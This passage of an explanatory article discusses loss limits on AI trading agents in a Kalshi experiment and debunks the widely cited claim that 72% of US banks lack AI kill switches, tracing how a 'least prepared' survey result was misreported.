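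The 15% cap also limits losses more tightly on Kalshi than a similar cap would for an options seller. An agent that buys a Kalshi contract can lose only the price it paid, so a $10,000 account could lose at most $1,500 on its first market.

Zhang and colleagues list no safeguard that halts an agent after a certain total loss. Such a halt could have stopped the worst agent before it lost 30.8%. The researchers had an easier task than a broker because they owned the money, wrote the software and had no customers asking for fewer restrictions.

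### Do 72% of US banks lack a kill switch?

Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* wrongly cites a survey in its introduction as finding that 72% of US banks lack kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting failures. This figure is widely repeated.

The figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a report by a company that sells compliance services to banks. In April 2026, it asked 230 US banking professionals in which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was "least prepared":

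- reporting AI failures to regulators, which 37.83% chose;
- kill-switch protocols for models, which 34.35% chose;
- compensating or otherwise helping affected customers;
- preparing for deliberate attacks.

The first two answers add up to about 72%, but respondents named only their bank's weakest area. Someone at a bank with a well-tested kill switch might still choose it if the other three areas were even stronger, and someone at a bank with no kill switch might choose reporting. So the answers can't show how many banks lack either of the first two. The survey also counted people rather than banks, and covered AI in general, including lending, fraud detection and debt collection.

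The meaning changed as the figure spread. In its press release of 28 May, Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34.35% as respondents who said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, then applied the claim to all 72% and to banks instead of respondents, although the article describes the question almost correctly.

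In the survey, 79 of the 230 respondents considered kill switches their institution's weakest area of incident response. Even asking a bank directly whether it has a kill switch would not show whether the switch works. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control". It would be more useful to ask banks and brokers when they last stopped a live AI system as a test, how long it took, and who had the authority to do it.
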